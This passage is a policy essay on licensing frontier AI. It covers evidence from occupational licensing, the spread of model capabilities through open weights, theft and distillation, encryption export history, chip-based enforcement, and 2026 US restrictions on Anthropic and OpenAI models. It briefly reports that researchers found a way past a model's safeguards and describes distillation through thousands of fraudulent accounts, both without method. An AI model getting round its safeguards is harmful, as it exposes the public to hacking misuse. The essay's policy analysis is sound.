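Capture theory explains some kinds of regulation better than others. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports that the economist Sam Peltzman thinks the theory fits trucking and occupational licenses well but fits environmental rules poorly. The post also suggests that capture is more likely where the government sets prices and conditions of entry. An AI license would have the aims of an environmental rule, but it would work by controlling entry, so the concern about capture still applies.

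### The midwives

In 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, and only eight states required them to have a license. By 1940 another 22 did. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared changes in maternal deaths in states that introduced a license with changes elsewhere over the same years. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so the reduction among their patients would have been about 18%, assuming that the license didn't change how many women used midwives.

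A general improvement in hygiene is unlikely to explain the fall. Antiseptic methods were spreading in those years, but deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, didn't fall when a state began licensing midwives.

The leading cause of death was an infection that midwives and doctors could carry on their hands, and a woman choosing a midwife could not see it. Even the lightest licenses, which a midwife could get after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, reduced deaths by about 5%. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school seem to have done better, but the data are also consistent with all the licenses working equally well. The effect was strongest in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the law more strictly.

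Doctors led the campaign against midwives, their competitors, which fits Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. They did so even though studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by a doctor than among those attended by a trained midwife. The licensing law served doctors' interests, but it also saved lives.

Licensing can also open a field to newcomers. The economist Jessica Kiser used data on births from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who weren't nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little sign of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

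### Dental assistants, electricians and Uber drivers

Evidence from other jobs is less favorable. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studies occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. It compares each occupation across states, and with other occupations in the same state, and finds that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment by about 29%. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but that made up for only about 80% of the increase in price. Licensing reduced the occupation's total value to workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher wages didn't make up for the cost of qualifying.

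When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within each state, the employment estimate dropped to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. Their overall result applies only to jobs that some states license and others don't. For jobs like medicine, which every state licenses, they estimate that a license raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50% and probably does more good than harm.

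*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a large website where people hire workers for home improvements. Customers responded more to a worker's reviews than to a license that the site had verified. Stricter state licensing requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. However, satisfaction is a poor measure of hidden danger, because a customer may rate an electrician highly without knowing that the wiring is faulty and could start a fire years later.

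*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared licensed and unlicensed drivers across the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston after deregulation. Uber matches passengers with drivers by distance, so whether a passenger gets a licensed driver is largely a matter of chance. The study found no consistent benefit from licensing in passengers' ratings or in measurements of how people drove. In Houston, drivers who started after deregulation did as well as those who had been licensed before it, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience. All the drivers still needed an ordinary driver's license, so the study shows only that requiring an occupational license as well added little.

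The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, made nine comparisons and found no case in which stricter licensing was associated with better service. Cosmetologists in New York did better than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the requirements are stricter.

### What carries over to dangerous AI

These results suggest that a license is more likely to help when its test covers something that matters for safety and when customers can't judge quality themselves. Early midwifery met both conditions, but Uber rides probably met neither, because passengers rate every trip and the test for the extra license covered little that Uber and the state hadn't already checked.

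Customers are even less able to judge the dangers of AI than they were to judge midwives. A hospital can learn from using a model that it is slow or often wrong, but not that it would help a stranger make a biological weapon. The hospital also has little reason to pay for protection against this, because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

Kleiner and Soltas leave harm to third parties out of their calculation. Licensing's benefit to third parties would reverse their result only if it were about as large as the value customers place on the required training. They find that implausible for the jobs they studied, but it is easy to imagine for a model that could help cause a pandemic. Their 12% loss is therefore weak evidence against licensing frontier models, though it is stronger evidence against licensing all sellers of low-risk products such as scheduling apps.

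The condition that the test must measure something important to safety is harder to meet. Health officials in 1920 knew that clean hands prevented the deadliest infection in childbirth, and an inspector could check whether a midwife had soap. AI evaluators know of no precaution that does as much for a frontier model, and their methods might miss a rise in risk. Regulators can already check some useful things, such as whether a company protects its model weights from theft and reports its accidents. A license based only on those checks would be more like Mississippi's midwife license, which required no exam, than a medical degree.

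### Too few developers to compare

Kleiner and Soltas compared about 20,000 combinations of state and occupation, and Anderson and colleagues used data on four decades of births. A license for frontier developers would apply to only a handful of companies, so its effects would probably be harder to measure.

Comparing a few licensed and unlicensed developers can give only weak evidence about whether licensing improves safety. Suppose that five developers work under a license while five similar ones, in another country, don't. Over several years, three of the ten have a serious accident, and all three are unlicensed. Even if the license made no difference, all three accidents would fall in the same group, licensed or unlicensed, one time in six. The regulator would also never find out how the companies it refused would have behaved.

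But if some states required hospitals to have a license to use diagnostic AI and others didn't, researchers could repeat the midwife study, measuring missed diagnoses instead of maternal deaths.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Without such data, a regulator has to work from assumptions about how often its test would be wrong. In an example with invented numbers, 100 companies apply to run an AI system, and 10 of them are unsafe. The test catches 8 of the unsafe companies, but it also fails 18 of the 90 safe ones. Each safe company that the regulator refuses costs the public $40 million in lost services and higher prices. Each unsafe company that operates causes expected harm of H.

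The license prevents the harm from 8 unsafe companies but turns away 18 safe ones, at a cost of 18 × $40 million, or $720 million. If H is the harm from one unsafe company, the license is worth having when 8 × H is more than $720 million, or H is above $90 million. Refusing everyone would stop the last 2 unsafe companies but turn away 72 more safe ones, at an additional cost of $2.88 billion. That is better than the license only if 2 × H is more than $2.88 billion, or H is above $1.44 billion.

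| Total cost to the public | H = $10 million | H = $500 million | H = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license: 10 unsafe companies operate | **$0.1 billion** | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Test: 2 unsafe operate, 18 safe refused | $0.74 billion | **$1.72 billion** | $10.72 billion |
| Refuse everyone: 90 safe refused | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | **$3.6 billion** |

The test is equally accurate in every column. An expected harm of $10 million might come from faulty office software, and licensing then costs far more than it saves. The middle column's $500 million could represent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, and there the test is the best choice. In the last column, even the 2 unsafe companies that pass the test do so much damage that a ban is cheapest. An opponent of licensing and a supporter of ControlAI's bans could therefore agree on how accurate the tests are and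 disagree only about H.

A better test would make licensing the best policy over a wider range of harms. If it caught 9 of the 10 unsafe companies and failed only 9 of the 90 safe ones, licensing would be worthwhile once the harm from an unsafe company reached $40 million, and would be better than a ban up to $3.24 billion. This is a strong reason to fund evaluations before deciding whether to require licenses.

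The example makes licensing look better than it is, because it assumes that every unsafe company applies for a license. It also assumes that every refusal does the same amount of harm. Turning away one electrician among hundreds barely affects prices, but turning away one of four frontier developers could leave customers with very little choice. With so few developers, a regulator might also hesitate to revoke the license of a company on which hospitals and the armed forces depend, and that company would then have less to lose by breaking the rules.

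### Letting newcomers in

Regulators can limit the damage to competition by using tiered licenses, which require less of applicants who can do less harm. The midwife study is the best evidence for such tiers, since even the lightest license saved lives. *Cosmetology Gets a Trim* (Acevedo Rebolledo, Blanchard and Cellini, 2025) found that when states cut the training hours they required, more students finished and tuition fell, with no detectable effect on cosmetologists' earnings. The study covered students and colleges, so it can't show whether customers were harmed. Tiers for AI would have to be based on what a system can do rather than company size, because a small start-up can run a dangerous system.

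Time limits can apply to the licensing law as well as to the license. Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio have mandatory sunset laws, which require legislators to review licensing rules periodically, and Plemmons and Timmons recommend in *Occupational Licensing* that other states consider them. Repeal is otherwise rare. In 2015, Timmons and Robert Thornton found only eight cases in the previous 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. An expiry date would matter more for AI, because a computing threshold can become obsolete within a few years, but it would also give companies regular chances to lobby for weaker rules.

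It also matters who runs the test, because practitioners often control the board that decides who may join their profession. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can face antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it. Much less evidence exists on whether outsiders make better licensing decisions. In AI, an examiner from a rival company would see the applicant's trade secrets and would profit if the license were refused, but many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

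A 1913 New York law let midwives in most of the state outside New York City qualify either by graduating from a recognized program or through supervised practice, which meant receiving a physician's instruction in at least 15 deliveries. The physicians were again competitors of the midwives they supervised. For AI, a public laboratory could supervise instead, letting a start-up run its model on a simulated power grid and recording what happened. Anderson and colleagues can't separate the effect of supervised practice from that of the other requirements, so we don't know how much it contributes to safety.

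Lawmakers could also deny established AI companies the exemptions that established workers often get. Some states exempted midwives who had already practiced for a certain number of years, so only newcomers had to qualify. Kleiner and Soltas note that such exemptions would help explain why people already in an occupation often support licensing it. An AI law could instead make every developer pass the same test for its next model, including any company that had lobbied for the law. If a company still supported licensing on those terms, it would be easier to believe that its concern was safety.

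## Can a license work when software can be copied?

An AI model is a file, so anyone who gets a copy and enough computers to run it has the same model as the license holder. The license holder still has the original and may never notice the copying. By contrast, an unlicensed midwife in 1920 still had to learn how to deliver a baby, and a company that can't get a license for a nuclear reactor would struggle to build one in secret.

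A license that restricts a capability works only while license holders alone have that capability. Others can gain it if the developer publishes the model's weights, someone steals them, a rival trains a new model on the original model's answers, or another developer independently builds a model with the same capability.

### Four ways for a capability to spread

Publishing a model is usually legal, and nobody can undo it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove a published model's safeguards and pass on copies. The Chinese company Moonshot attaches conditions to its open model Kimi K3, but they are a private contract. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while companies that use it only in-house do not.

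American policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favors open models.

Theft includes leaks by people the owner trusted. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online within a week of their release to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early-access customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Both leaks apparently came from sources that had passed vetting. Thieves may also take the knowledge needed to build a model. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers.

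Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a cap on each customer's requests would have to be very tight to stop it.

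Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but the US government has since made a broader one. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies, including those Anthropic accused, and say the campaigns began by late 2024. The agencies say distillation makes developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

Independent discovery is the hardest to prevent because it requires no contact with the license holder. Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly and vets every customer, a rival may still train a model with the same capabilities.

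### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

An experience threshold would not guarantee that organizations keep their copies safe. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has decades of experience with secrets and vets its staff far more thoroughly than any AI company vets customers, but it lost control of EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers.

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone might have taken the tool, and Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. The public still doesn't know how the group got it.

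On May 12, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack, which American officials estimated did $10 billion in damage.

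Using a secret software tool can reveal enough for others to copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published those tools. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. Similarly, the answers an AI model gives to customers can help a rival copy the model.

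The fix for EternalBlue had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so most victims could have protected themselves. A licensing authority can require strong security, as *Certified Safe* does, but it should assume that a license holder's copy will sometimes be stolen. The authority would then need to know at once. A duty to report a suspected theft within hours would have helped English hospitals more than evidence that the NSA was competent.

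### Weaknesses found by two companies

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

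The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there for anyone to find. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. British officials have also confirmed the discovery, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

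The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. Her essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to repair systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for her work on cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her essay in defense of continuing to test their models.

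This is good evidence that discoveries recur, though it doesn't show how quickly. The companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. They also have similar resources and some of the world's best models, so a third developer with fewer resources and weaker models might take much longer.

Earlier secrets in cryptography lasted for years. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to send secret messages without sharing a key beforehand. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA. IBM discovered a powerful method of breaking codes in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, and two Israeli academics published it about 16 years later. AI will probably shorten such intervals, because a company looking for a weakness can now run many copies of a model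 instead of waiting for one of the few capable mathematicians to take an interest.

A license required only for public release would not have applied to these discoveries, since neither company had released the model that made them. A license to develop models could have required the companies to report the weaknesses, which they did voluntarily.

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones range from about three to eight months. Most researchers take an open model's score and find when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026) does this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates from several of Epoch's own studies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own set of tests. AISI measures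 hacking ability, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
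| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

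The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. The gap shows no clear long-term trend. AISI's estimate for hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and later narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

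All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government estimating how long a discovery like the one in cryptography will stay secret should therefore expect an open model to take somewhat longer to make the same discovery than the table suggests.

An average can also hide the ability that makes a model dangerous. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder reports that in one test the leading American models produced complete attacks on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM-5.2, produced none. It suggests that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may explain the weakness. A distilled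 model may do well on the kinds of questions its developer thought to ask and badly on the rest.

That advantage may not have lasted long. In October, Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would have passed the July test, because starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it is still a serious ability for a model that nobody can recall.

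By these numbers, an American license for publishing weights might gain nothing on its own, because Chinese companies make the best open models. If American developers stopped publishing and Chinese ones didn't, the gap in December 2026 would still be 93 days. If Chinese developers stopped and American ones didn't, it would be 177 days, a gain of about three months. A larger gain might require both countries to restrict publication.

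### What someone with a copy still lacks

Anyone who copies a model still needs computers to run it. TechInformed gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes. A leading AI chip of 2024 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 35 chips, which would cost about $1 million at $30,000 each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

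A million dollars is a lot for one person, but not for a criminal gang or a small company. They could also rent 35 chips for $105 an hour, at $3 per chip. Someone using a commercial service would pay only for the work done. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models whose performance they roughly matched or trailed.

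Being able to run a copied model cheaply on a single attempt doesn't give someone the resources of a leading lab, which can run thousands of copies on hard problems for weeks. But the hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

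Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief the next version, the developer's fixes or the people who know how to improve it. If better models come out every few months, a thief who wants the best one has to steal again. This protects a company's profits better than it protects the public, because last year's model remains just as dangerous to anyone who hasn't improved their defenses.

Copying software helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to run it safely, because lawful uses depend more on data and operating skill. A start-up that copies a model for switching circuits still needs an accurate description of the regional grid, live readings from its substations and staff who can take over when the program fails. A hospital needs patient records and doctors who can recognize a bad recommendation. An attacker needs much less, because one success in 100 attempts may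 be enough, while a grid operator with that record could not stay in business.

### How long until others can afford it

Someone who can't get the weights has to reproduce the capability. Suppose that this costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, the cost is C/gᵗ. An actor with a budget of B can afford it when C/gᵗ = B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a capability costs $100 million and an actor has $1 million, C/B is 100. The actor must wait ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years, if costs fall threefold a year, and two years if they fall tenfold.

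A reasonable estimate is that training costs are now falling by a factor of three to four a year. *Certified Safe* projects a fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028, which is a factor of about 3.5 a year. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That alone would cut costs by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and cheaper chips reduce them further.

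| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| Factor of 3.5 | 3.7 years | 6.6 months |
| Factor of 10 | 2 years | 3.6 months |

These waits are uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. That range alone would put the wait for the actor with $1 million between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Distillation, which means training on another model's answers, shortens the wait. If it halves the cost, an actor saves 6.6 months when costs fall by a factor of 3.5 a year.

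In September 2026, Epoch AI also estimated that the price users pay to have a model answer questions at a given benchmark level was falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate doesn't cover the cost of training a model from scratch, which a newcomer without any weights has to pay, so putting 13 into the formula would give a misleadingly short wait of 1.8 years.

Published weights remove the cost of training. If a company with $50 million reproduces the capability after 6.6 months and publishes the weights, an actor with $1 million no longer has to wait 3.7 years. The delay for everyone depends on how soon the richest developer willing to publish can reproduce the capability, or on the first successful theft if that comes sooner. This is why the measured gap is months, even though it would take years before most people could afford to train a frontier model themselves.

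Under the formula, raising a developer's cost tenfold, for instance by denying it efficient chips, would make a restriction last about 1.8 years longer if the cost falls by a factor of 3.5 each year. Persuading developers with large budgets not to publish may extend it more.

### When encryption needed an export license

The United States has already tried to license software that people could copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, and anyone who wanted to export one needed a license from the State Department. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it.

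In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated books more leniently than disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

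The rules had more effect on large companies. Netscape could sell its browser with strong encryption in the United States, but the version it could easily export used 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one in eight days using about 120 workstations. American companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere.

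Daniel Bernstein challenged the licenses in court in 1995. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a license. He argued that source code is how programmers express ideas to one another, and that making him ask permission to publish it therefore violated his right to free speech.

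A federal judge agreed in 1996, and an appeals court panel did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The panel objected that the rules let officials refuse a license without clear standards, a firm deadline, or prompt court review. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they did, the government let people export publicly available source code if they notified it. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old system.

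The case is therefore a warning to anyone drafting an AI license rather than a binding rule against one. His argument fits model weights less well than source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading trillions of numbers. A court might still treat weights as speech, or it might treat them as a machine. Requiring a license to publish papers that explain how to train a model would be much closer to what the panel rejected.

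Encryption was harder to control than frontier AI, because PGP ran on a home computer and one skilled person could write a substitute. Export rules still kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for several years. They worked best on law-abiding companies and left those companies' customers less secure, even long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

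### Where enforcement can still work

Computer chips are harder to copy than software. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms spread easily, while a chip can be in only one place. A few companies dominate the supply, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

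O'Gara and colleagues describe several features that manufacturers could build into AI chips:

- A chip could report its location, so that an owner could prove it hadn't gone to a banned buyer.
- Encrypted connections could limit how many chips work together, which would prevent a large training run on chips sold for smaller jobs.
- A chip could keep a record of how much computation a training run used, and let a regulator verify it without seeing the developer's secrets.
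- A chip could run only while its owner held a valid digital license for it.

The last of these would give a regulator a way to enforce its decisions that it otherwise lacks. If a company lost its license to develop AI, its chips would stop working when their digital licenses ran out, so it could not simply ignore the decision. However, a government or rich company with its own engineers could take a chip apart to disable the lock, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers as an unsolved problem. The locks could also expose trade secrets or help a government spy on people. New chip features take years to reach production, and the locks would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

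Chip controls are much better at restricting training than at restricting copies. A developer may need more than 100,000 leading chips to train a frontier model, and a building full of them is hard to hide, but about 35 chips can hold a copy of Kimi K3. ControlAI's proposed license for data centers is one of the strictest, but it would start at about a hundred such chips, so it would not cover someone with only 35.

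Cloud companies can check who rents their computers. Identity checks work poorly when each account only needs to look ordinary on its own, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts at Anthropic show. They should work better on someone who rents thousands of chips for months, since a fake company that size needs a bank, a large budget and a believable reason. A cloud company can also refuse to host a dangerous open model. That would stop some casual users, but not anyone with their own chips or a less careful supplier.

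Copying weakens a license least when the license covers the place where AI is used. Inspectors can visit a hospital or a grid control room and ask which model it runs and who supervises the model, wherever the file came from. A start-up that wants to switch circuits with an open-weight model can download it in an afternoon, but it can't connect the model to the grid without the cooperation of companies that already answer to a regulator. It would also need paying customers. A license can therefore govern lawful use of a model that anyone can copy, as long as the use requires a building, customers or a connection to someone else's equipment.

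### Using the time

Even a restriction that fails within months may be worth having if people use those months to protect themselves. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Project Glasswing is an attempt to use that time. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter described "a limited window" to strengthen defenses.

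Whether a delay is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, up to 207 days after their statement, with critical systems done sooner. A model seven months behind theirs would arrive at about the time they finished, and one three months behind would arrive well before that. Both companies have expert staff and knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else. A hospital with equipment that its supplier no longer updates will be slower, as WannaCry showed.

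Some damage can't be prevented by acting later. According to the NSA's advisory, which Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information that they hope to decrypt later. Changing the encryption next year would protect only messages sent after the change.

Secrecy can also slow defenders. Goldwasser attributes much of the strength of modern cryptography to open research and outsiders' attempts to break it. Outside experts can't check whether a repair works if they aren't allowed to see the weakness it fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit this problem by telling the government and recommending standards they say are unaffected, so that others can switch without knowing the details. A developer that withheld a dangerous capability and told nobody would lose most of the benefit of the delay.

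| Use of AI | What a restriction can do after copying becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Running a hospital or power grid | Keep working, because inspectors can reach the site |
| Selling an AI service to the public | Keep working on companies with customers and assets in the country |
| Training a new frontier model | Work while training needs many specialized chips |
| Hacking with an open or stolen model | Delay attackers by months, if other countries' developers don't publish first |
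| Getting advice on making a biological weapon | Delay access to the advice, while controls on laboratories and materials remain |

The last two rows include the harms that most worry supporters of licenses for frontier models. For hacking, a delay of a few months can be valuable because software companies can fix many flaws in that time. Defenses against a new disease take longer to build, and a government can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as Microsoft distributed its fix for Windows. A restriction on biological capabilities would have to last years to give comparable protection. Developers in several countries would have to stop publishing models with those capabilities and guard the weights from thieves as capable as those who stole from the NSA.

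## Can governments decide fairly who may deploy?

Where a restriction is effective, officials have to decide who gets permission. A fair system would publish its rules in advance, apply them equally to rivals, decide by a known date and let a court review the decision. In June 2026 the US government twice decided who could use a frontier model. It fell short on all four counts, although the danger it was responding to was probably real. China publishes much more about how it approves AI services, but it tests mostly for forbidden speech.

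### An order that disclaims licensing

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered. The developer could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. This part of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

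The 30 days cover only the time before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. The order also has a clause, standard in executive orders, under which it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks officials favored a rival can't sue under it.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, points out other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order provides no new money, and it would put sensitive details about models into federal computer systems, which hackers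 might target. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue suggests that this last risk is serious.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On June 12 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company said it couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on public sale.

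The letter reportedly followed a complaint from another US company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards and could reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Outsiders could not judge who was right. The government had published neither the letter nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* came out that month.

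The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Mayer Brown finds three things new in this one:

- The department appears to have treated a model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule, which the administration has chosen not to enforce, covered only a model's weights.
- It treated remote access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the software, was not one.
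- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world.

On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

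The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

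The restriction also affected customers who had not been accused of any wrongdoing. A utility that had built its circuit-switching program on Fable 5 would have lost the program overnight, however well it had run its grid. Even if officials had named it a trusted partner, it would have had to switch to Mythos 5 or wait until July. The start-up in the power grid example would have been unaffected because it ran its own copy of an open-weight model. A utility that relies on a model the government can have switched off therefore needs a backup for political decisions as well as technical failures.

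### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead, after showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities, it first released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

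The delay lasted 12 days, compared with 18 for the controls on Anthropic's models, and nobody lost a service they were already using. OpenAI did not need a license, and it presented the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. But it agreed to the request two weeks after seeing the controls imposed on Anthropic.

### The framework that few people have read

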